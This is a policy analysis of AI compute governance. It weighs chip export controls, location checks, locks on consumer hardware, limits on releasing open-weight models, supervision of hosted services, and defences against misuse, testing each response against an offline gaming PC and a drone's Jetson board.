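The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched public documents and trade data for chips that the records named explicitly. It concluded that its count was almost certainly too low, partly because its government records covered only six months. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Bloomberg and the New York Times have reported to be Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This is a reason to investigate, but imports to Southeast Asia do not by themselves show that the chips went on to China.

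CSET calls it "indisputable" that diversion happens but says the exact volume is unknown. That seems right, because any estimate that corrects for missed cases depends heavily on a guess about how many were missed.

Companies can also get round the rules by ordering chips through front companies instead of smuggling finished ones. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had TSMC make more than 2 million chips this way. That is about 14 times the CNAS median for smuggled chips in 2024, although the two figures count different kinds of chip. Because TSMC made all of them, tighter checks there could close most of this route. There is no comparable point of control for the boards in drones, which are lawful to make and sell.

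Russia's supply of data-centre chips may have been more fragile than its supply of Jetsons. According to RBC-Ukraine, the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus found that disruptions to the flow of H100 and H200 chips into Russia through China coincided with Huang's brief departure from Nvidia. Chinese intermediaries ran short and tried to order from an independent American supplier, which refused because it feared prosecution. This is one episode, and the timing alone does not establish a cause, but one would expect such disruption when few sellers have the chips and buyers cannot easily replace a seller who refuses.

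### What a location check could have caught

The table compares the two kinds of hardware. The prices come from the V2U's module and the Indian shipment, and the totals are based on an assumed eight chips per server.

| | Jetson board in a drone | Data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price | $249 | About $270,000 a server |
| Number needed | One for each drone | Thousands in one place for a large training run |
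| Cost of a useful quantity | $249,000 for 1,000 drones | About $340 million for 10,000 chips |
| Traceability | At best to the first distributor, by the part's markings | Through the server maker, the buyer and online checks |
| Use of a location check | None once the drone is offline | Shows when a server goes missing or answers from too far away |

A signed ping could have helped an inspector detect the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case. An empty server can pass for a real one in a warehouse, but it has no key to sign a reply. Real servers running in China would have answered a landmark server in Southeast Asia too slowly to be nearby. If the smugglers had kept the real servers offline, an inspector would at least have known which machines to ask to see switched on. The servers that went from India to Russia would have failed the same check if somebody had recorded India as their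 approved location.

American officials have already used a cruder form of tracking. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), a Reuters report, describes how they hid location devices in selected shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. That works for a few suspicious shipments of very expensive goods, but it would make little sense for a parcel of $249 boards.

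Location checks would have missed other routes into the data-centre market. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement by Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, that lists smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as separate problems. A location check would not flag a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, because the chip is where its owner says it is. Checks on Nvidia's products would also not have detected the chips TSMC allegedly made for Huawei.

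A check on the Jetson in the Monochrome missile would have had to raise an alarm before the board went into the weapon. Until then the board was probably in a box, a warehouse or a workshop, and it may have had no power for much of that time. If the board had gone online in Shenzhen, Nvidia would have seen an uncontrolled product in a city where anyone may lawfully own one. Nvidia could have identified a problem only if the board had connected from inside Russia, and a missile factory has no reason to let it connect.

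## Policy proposals for AI that runs on ordinary devices

Remote checks on chips would probably not have stopped the Jetson in the Monochrome missile. Governments have five broad ways to respond to AI on such hardware. They can keep hardware rules narrow and accept that these devices will not be covered, extend the rules to consumer chips, limit which models developers publish, supervise the companies that run models for others, or regulate harmful uses and strengthen the defences against them.

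Two devices make a good test of each proposal. One is a home computer with an RTX 5090 that runs a 4-bit copy of Qwen 3.8 27B offline. The other is a $249 board in a drone that runs a small vision model. Neither involves a cloud provider, an account or an outside observer.

Many lawful users want to run AI models on their own machines. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how the US government can run gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, on classified machines with no internet connection. The government needs no contract with OpenAI and has no usage policy to follow.

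### Keeping hardware rules narrow

Most specialists in hardware governance would apply the rules to large clusters and training runs and deliberately exempt both test devices.

Sastry and colleagues recognise that this works far better for overseeing the best models than for controlling a fixed ability, such as writing working attacks on browsers.

Narrow rules can also miss some developers. Ansari points to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. The new model can perform nearly as well with much less computation, so its training may stay below every legal threshold. Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to pretrain it.

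This is still the least intrusive of the five responses, and faster phones do not weaken it. It does not cover misuse by small groups or AI in weapons, which would need a separate policy.

### Extending controls to consumer chips

Some researchers think that once developers publish a model's weights, governments can act only on hardware. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to open models moves the risk elsewhere unless governments also regulate the hardware. A government that followed this argument fully would have to regulate consumer chips too, since small open models run on them.

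Usage meters and location checks would do little on such chips. Signed software looks more promising, because a device can check a signature without going online. A full version would work like this:

1. The maker puts a secret key in the chip, as phone makers and Nvidia already do.
2. When the device starts, it checks that an approved body has signed its operating system.
3. The operating system refuses to run any program that lacks an approved signature.
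4. Approved programs load a model only if its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, is on an approved list.

The third step is the main problem. Running a language model is mainly multiplication, and a competent programmer can write the software in under a thousand lines. An owner who can run a home-made program can therefore skip the fourth step. To control models, the maker would have to lock the whole computer, as Sony and Nintendo do with games consoles.

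A list of banned models wouldn't work, because changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint. A list of approved models would be more oppressive, and somebody would have to approve each variant. Researchers and hobbyists alter models all the time, and Puri found test results for more than 5,000 open models on one leaderboard.

#### Costs to owners

Students and scientists write and run their own programs every day, and on a locked computer they would need permission to do so. Security researchers would also need permission to run the programs they use to look for flaws in the lock itself.

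Requiring secure identities for device parts would also make repair harder. If a device must recognise a key in each part, its maker decides whose spare parts work. Apple has already tied some iPhone parts to individual phones, and in 2024 Oregon passed a law against the practice. A government mandate would give manufacturers a legal excuse for it.

How much privacy people lose depends on the design. A signature check needn't report anything to anyone, but a system that recorded which models people ran, or what they asked, would be far more invasive. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares monitoring individual queries to surveillance of communications, and says it is unclear how much of it existing privacy laws allow. That comparison is about commercial services, and the objection is surely stronger for a computer in someone's home.

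#### Power over the list

Whoever controls the list of approved software could use it for other purposes. Sastry and colleagues, quoted by Gomes, warn that compute governance can "prop up the powerful" and entrench authoritarian governments. A government could start by blocking models that help people make weapons and later block models that criticise it, and owners of locked computers would have no way around this.

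In 2021, Apple planned to have iPhones compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that governments could demand that Apple add other material to the list. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, even though few purposes have wider public support than fighting child abuse.

The Clinton administration went further in 1993, when it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones. Two government agencies would hold the keys. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could block the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the phones, and the plan had failed by 1996.

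Gomes proposes several safeguards:

- Independent auditors should be able to inspect a tamper-evident log of every licence and every act of enforcement.
- The rules should expire unless legislators renew them.
- The standards should be open, so that no single company or country controls them.

Safeguards such as an enforcement log and an expiry date would help in a data centre, where the log would mostly concern companies. On personal devices, the log would record what private people had tried to run. An expiry date also does less good once every new computer has the lock built in, because the next government can switch it back on.

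#### The two test devices

The home computer in the test was built without such a lock. A rule for new machines would not affect it, so its owner could keep using it for years and then buy the next one in a country without the rule.

The drone's maker can avoid such controls even more easily. On a board like the Jetson, the company that builds the finished product normally installs its own signing keys to stop others from tampering with it, so the protection serves the drone maker. If Nvidia kept the keys and approved every program itself, many honest customers would probably move to Rockchip. The controls that lasted on consumer products did so largely because users or makers gained from them, and here both would lose.

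A more modest version, in which sellers record the identities of gaming cards sold in bulk, makes some sense. It would help investigators notice a cluster built from thousands of cards. This would help deny compute to rivals without locking anyone's computer, though it would do nothing about either test device.

### Limiting the release of dangerous models

A government could instead act on the model before anyone downloads it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiered release, in which developers would assess each model's risks before release and the results would determine how openly they could share it.

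The assessment has to cover what the model can do after somebody removes its safeguards, since removing them from Llama 2 Chat cost only $200. OpenAI tested for this before it published gpt-oss. It trained the larger of the two models to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks, and judged that the result still fell short of OpenAI's own danger threshold.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) suggests ways to make such tests affordable for small developers. Governments could run the tests for free and offer a safety accreditation, which developers could use to attract customers or get cheaper insurance. Caputo also proposes that a government or private body hold sensitive datasets, such as those useful for dangerous biology, and let only vetted researchers use them. This could affect even offline computers, because their owners can fine-tune models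 only on data they have. Caputo doubts that data will be the main limit on AI progress, so the idea suits narrow fields best.

#### Why nobody can recall published weights

A model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. A home connection running at 100 megabits per second can download the 17 GB file for Qwen 3.8 27B in 23 minutes, and the file fits on a cheap memory stick. The software that runs the model does not need to contact the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off.

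European law lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The provider can shut down the service for a closed model, but if it has published the weights, it has to delete its own download page and ask other sites to do the same. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta got some copies removed through legal notices, but others stayed online. Taha Research Platform's *Weights Proliferation* (2026) cites LLaMA as the case that demonstrated this problem.

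A mistaken assessment also does more harm when a release is permanent. Better tools and longer reasoning can make a model more dangerous after release. A company that hosts its model can then test it again and tighten access, but a developer who has published the weights can only warn people.

#### What a ban could cover

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could enforce it. The answers depend largely on which act the law forbids. A ban on publishing would bind developers in the country that passed it, and a ban on hosting would bind download sites. Only a ban on possession would reach offline home computers, and police would have to search private machines to enforce it.

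American free-speech law adds another obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Any useful measure must therefore come before publication. The United States currently does little at that stage. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the government's new voluntary safety review exempts American companies' open-weight models.

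#### One country is not enough

Raschka's December measurements show that one country acting alone could achieve little by banning open releases. A US ban would still have left open-weight models 93 days behind the best closed model, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. A Chinese ban would have increased the lag to at most 177 days, which is how far the best American open-weight model trails.

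Those models are too large for the home computer in the test. Among models that fit on one gaming card, the gap between the two countries was even smaller. On Epoch AI's general index, China's Qwen 3.6 was only three points ahead of Google's Gemma 4 in April 2026. Stopping wouldn't make much difference unless both countries did it.

In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI, but also for AI to stay secure and controllable. Some observers took the call for open-source AI as a decision in favour of open release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads the speech as a sign that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

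American industry opposes limits on open-weight models. In an open letter of 24 July, companies including Nvidia argued that restrictions would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, 2026). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing limits because it sells the chips that run open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists similar drawbacks, including the loss of cheap models for Western firms and slower adoption of AI.

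The case for limiting open weights depends on how much harm they add beyond what people could do without them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study that found only weak evidence of added harm from the most commonly cited misuses. That conclusion was fair in 2024, but it is harder to defend for hacking now that GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on Firefox.

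Release limits could keep a future dangerous model off home computers if the main countries developing AI agreed to them. They would not affect Qwen 3.8 27B, which people already have. They would also not stop drones, because one engineer can train a drone's vision model, with a few million parameters, on a single gaming card.

### Supervising services and inference

Most people use AI through a company's servers, and the company can watch and limit what they do. In *Beyond Training*, the most detailed study of this approach, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms that act when a model runs, using the same four-level scale as the earlier study of hardware. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it, and seven enforce limits.

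Ansari examined documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them dated May 2026. Fifteen mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial production, two need some further engineering, two need research, and one is speculative. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five, and rated the other two one step less ready.

"In production" means that a company already uses the technology, often for billing or to prevent abuse. A regulator may not be able to rely on the records, because outsiders mostly have to trust what the provider reports. Mechanisms that would let outsiders verify which model produced an answer are among the least developed.

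The table takes six of the mechanisms and adds what would happen to each on the offline home computer.

| Mechanism | In commercial services | On the offline computer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens | All four providers count them for each request | Only the owner can see the count |
| Accounts and request logs | OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default | There is no account |
| Rate limits | Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute | The speed of the chip is the only limit |
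| Output filters | Providers' software can block an answer | The owner can leave the filter out |
| Suspension | Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access | There is no service to suspend |
| Reports of capability tests | Several providers offer tools that produce them | A report made before release still describes the original model |

Ansari states that the ratings cover commercial providers and treats local use as a gap. Ansari also assesses how well each mechanism would hold up against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an unskilled user of a commercial service, but only three help at all against a state that runs models on its own servers, and none of those is adequate. The owner of an offline computer has far less skill and money than a state, but also doesn't need anyone else's servers.

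Ansari would fall back on governing the chips that local models run on. This is a weak fallback because the hardware mechanisms that work today don't reach offline computers either.

Supervising services is more useful for open-weight models that are too large for most people to run themselves, such as Amazon's Ergo, because hosting companies can identify customers and refuse some of them. Ansari compares this with the rules that make banks identify customers and report suspicious payments. Those rules took about 30 years to build and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions. Without similar international coordination, customers could move to a host in a country with looser rules, or to networks such as Petals, which splits a model across many people's computers.

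Strict control of hosted models can also drive users to local ones. Lawfare reports that after the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic's Fable 5 and then reversed the decision, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and Palantir urged customers to use open weights. These sales pitches don't show how many users switched, but they suggest that customers were worried about export controls.

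### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

The last response applies regardless of which chip or model somebody used. Fraud is the clearest case. A rule that staff must telephone a known number before any large transfer works equally well whether a person, a data centre or an offline computer produced the e-mail requesting it. The rule also helps against cloned voices, because the employee places the call. Since no compute threshold can separate fraud from ordinary work, as Puri found, checks like this are the practical option.

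Software repair is harder. The attacks on Firefox used security fixes that had not yet reached users, so faster updates would have blocked them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests that defenders use open models to sort possible flaws, draft repairs and examine private code that a company can't send to an outside service. It also warns that a cheap model that raises many false alarms can increase the total cost, since a person or another program has to check each one. Defenders who rely on cheap models may only move the delay from finding flaws to fixing them.

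Defence also makes the narrow approach to hardware useful. Overseeing the largest developers gives early warning, but this helps only if banks, software companies and hospitals act on it in time, and many of them are slow to do so.

Some harms require a physical step that a government can control. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a militia's drone needs explosives as well as a processor. Such controls don't remove the worry about biology, where Pilz and colleagues doubt that defence will keep up.

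Defenders can act against the drone itself. Ukraine hangs nets over roads near the front, which stop drones regardless of their software. Jamming the radio link works poorly against a drone that steers itself. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whichever chip guides the weapon, but enforcing them depends on someone being able to punish the attacker. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The law can work better for police surveillance cameras, at least where courts are independent, because a police force is easier to find and sue than an anonymous drone operator.

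### Will compute monitoring grow or fade?

Like Ord, Caputo thought in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits, which would make thresholds based on it less reliable. Caputo concludes that governments will probably need some broader form of compute governance, with wider monitoring, because using more compute improves models fairly reliably in many fields.

One version would count all the compute used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report any customer, unless already trusted or authorised, whose inference compute exceeded a threshold set above the compute used to train the model.

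That threshold would be very high. Caputo puts the training data of leading models at about 15 trillion tokens. Since training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, a customer would have to process roughly 45 trillion tokens to use as much computation as training did. That is 450,000 times as many tokens as AISI allowed for one attempt at its simulated network attack. The rule could catch a state or a company running an enormous project, but it would miss a criminal attacking a single target, even if the criminal used a rented server.

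Lee Alexander takes nearly the opposite view in *The Efficiency Shock in AI Governance* (2026). According to Ansari, Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models have made controlling AI through compute partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the United States was tightening chip controls. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by only six or seven months on hacking tests.

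These figures don't show that compute has stopped mattering. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, and Chinese developers have also used smuggled and rented chips. If they distil American models, their progress also depends partly on American companies' compute. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* called the idea that compute had become less important misleading back at the time of the first DeepSeek shock. Scarce chips also limit how many customers a company can serve, which test scores don't measure.

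Evidence could prove each position wrong. Caputo accepts that monitoring may fail if models can reach dangerous abilities without unusual amounts of compute. An RTX 5090 writing 110 tokens a second produces about 67 million tokens in a week. If a model on one card could regularly complete AISI's whole network attack with that many tokens, cloud monitoring would miss a serious threat. Fraud and propaganda already need much less compute, but the best open models for advanced hacking still don't fit on a gaming card.

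Alexander's argument would look weaker if open-weight models fell further behind, or if the useful ones grew so large that nearly everyone had to rent a server to run them. The lag has stayed at a few months, which supports Alexander, but the best open models are already too large for most homes, which weakens the argument somewhat. A decision by China to stop open releases would also help restore some control, though Alexander could fairly reply that this control would come from limits on publishing, not from chips.

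Caputo's argument seems stronger for projects that need thousands of chips, and Alexander's for harm that a single machine can do. Wider monitoring of cloud companies could therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't cover either test device.

### Where governments have tried each response

In the table, "untried" means that no government has put the response into force for that aim.

| Response | Oversight of the largest training runs | Denying rivals computing power | Misuse by small groups | Weapons and surveillance devices |
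|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hardware rules | Tried through training thresholds; compulsory on-chip checks untried | Tried since 2022, with leaks through smuggling and rented chips | Left out on purpose | Left out on purpose |
| Controls on consumer chips | Untried | Export licences for the RTX 4090; on-chip controls untried | Untried | Sanctions on ordinary chips for Russia, which raised prices; on-chip controls untried |
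| Limits on releasing models | Compulsory safety duties in Europe, voluntary review in the United States | Washington dropped a control on unpublished weights without enforcing it | Developers' own choice; a binding ban on publishing is untried | Untried, and small vision models are easy to train |
| Supervision of services | Compulsory reports of heavy inference untried | US rule on remote access since November 2026, too new to judge | Providers limit hosted models; no effect offline | No service to supervise once the model is on the device |
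| Rules on use, and defences | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Tried through fraud checks and software updates | Laws of war, physical defences and European limits on police facial recognition; a treaty on autonomous weapons is untried |
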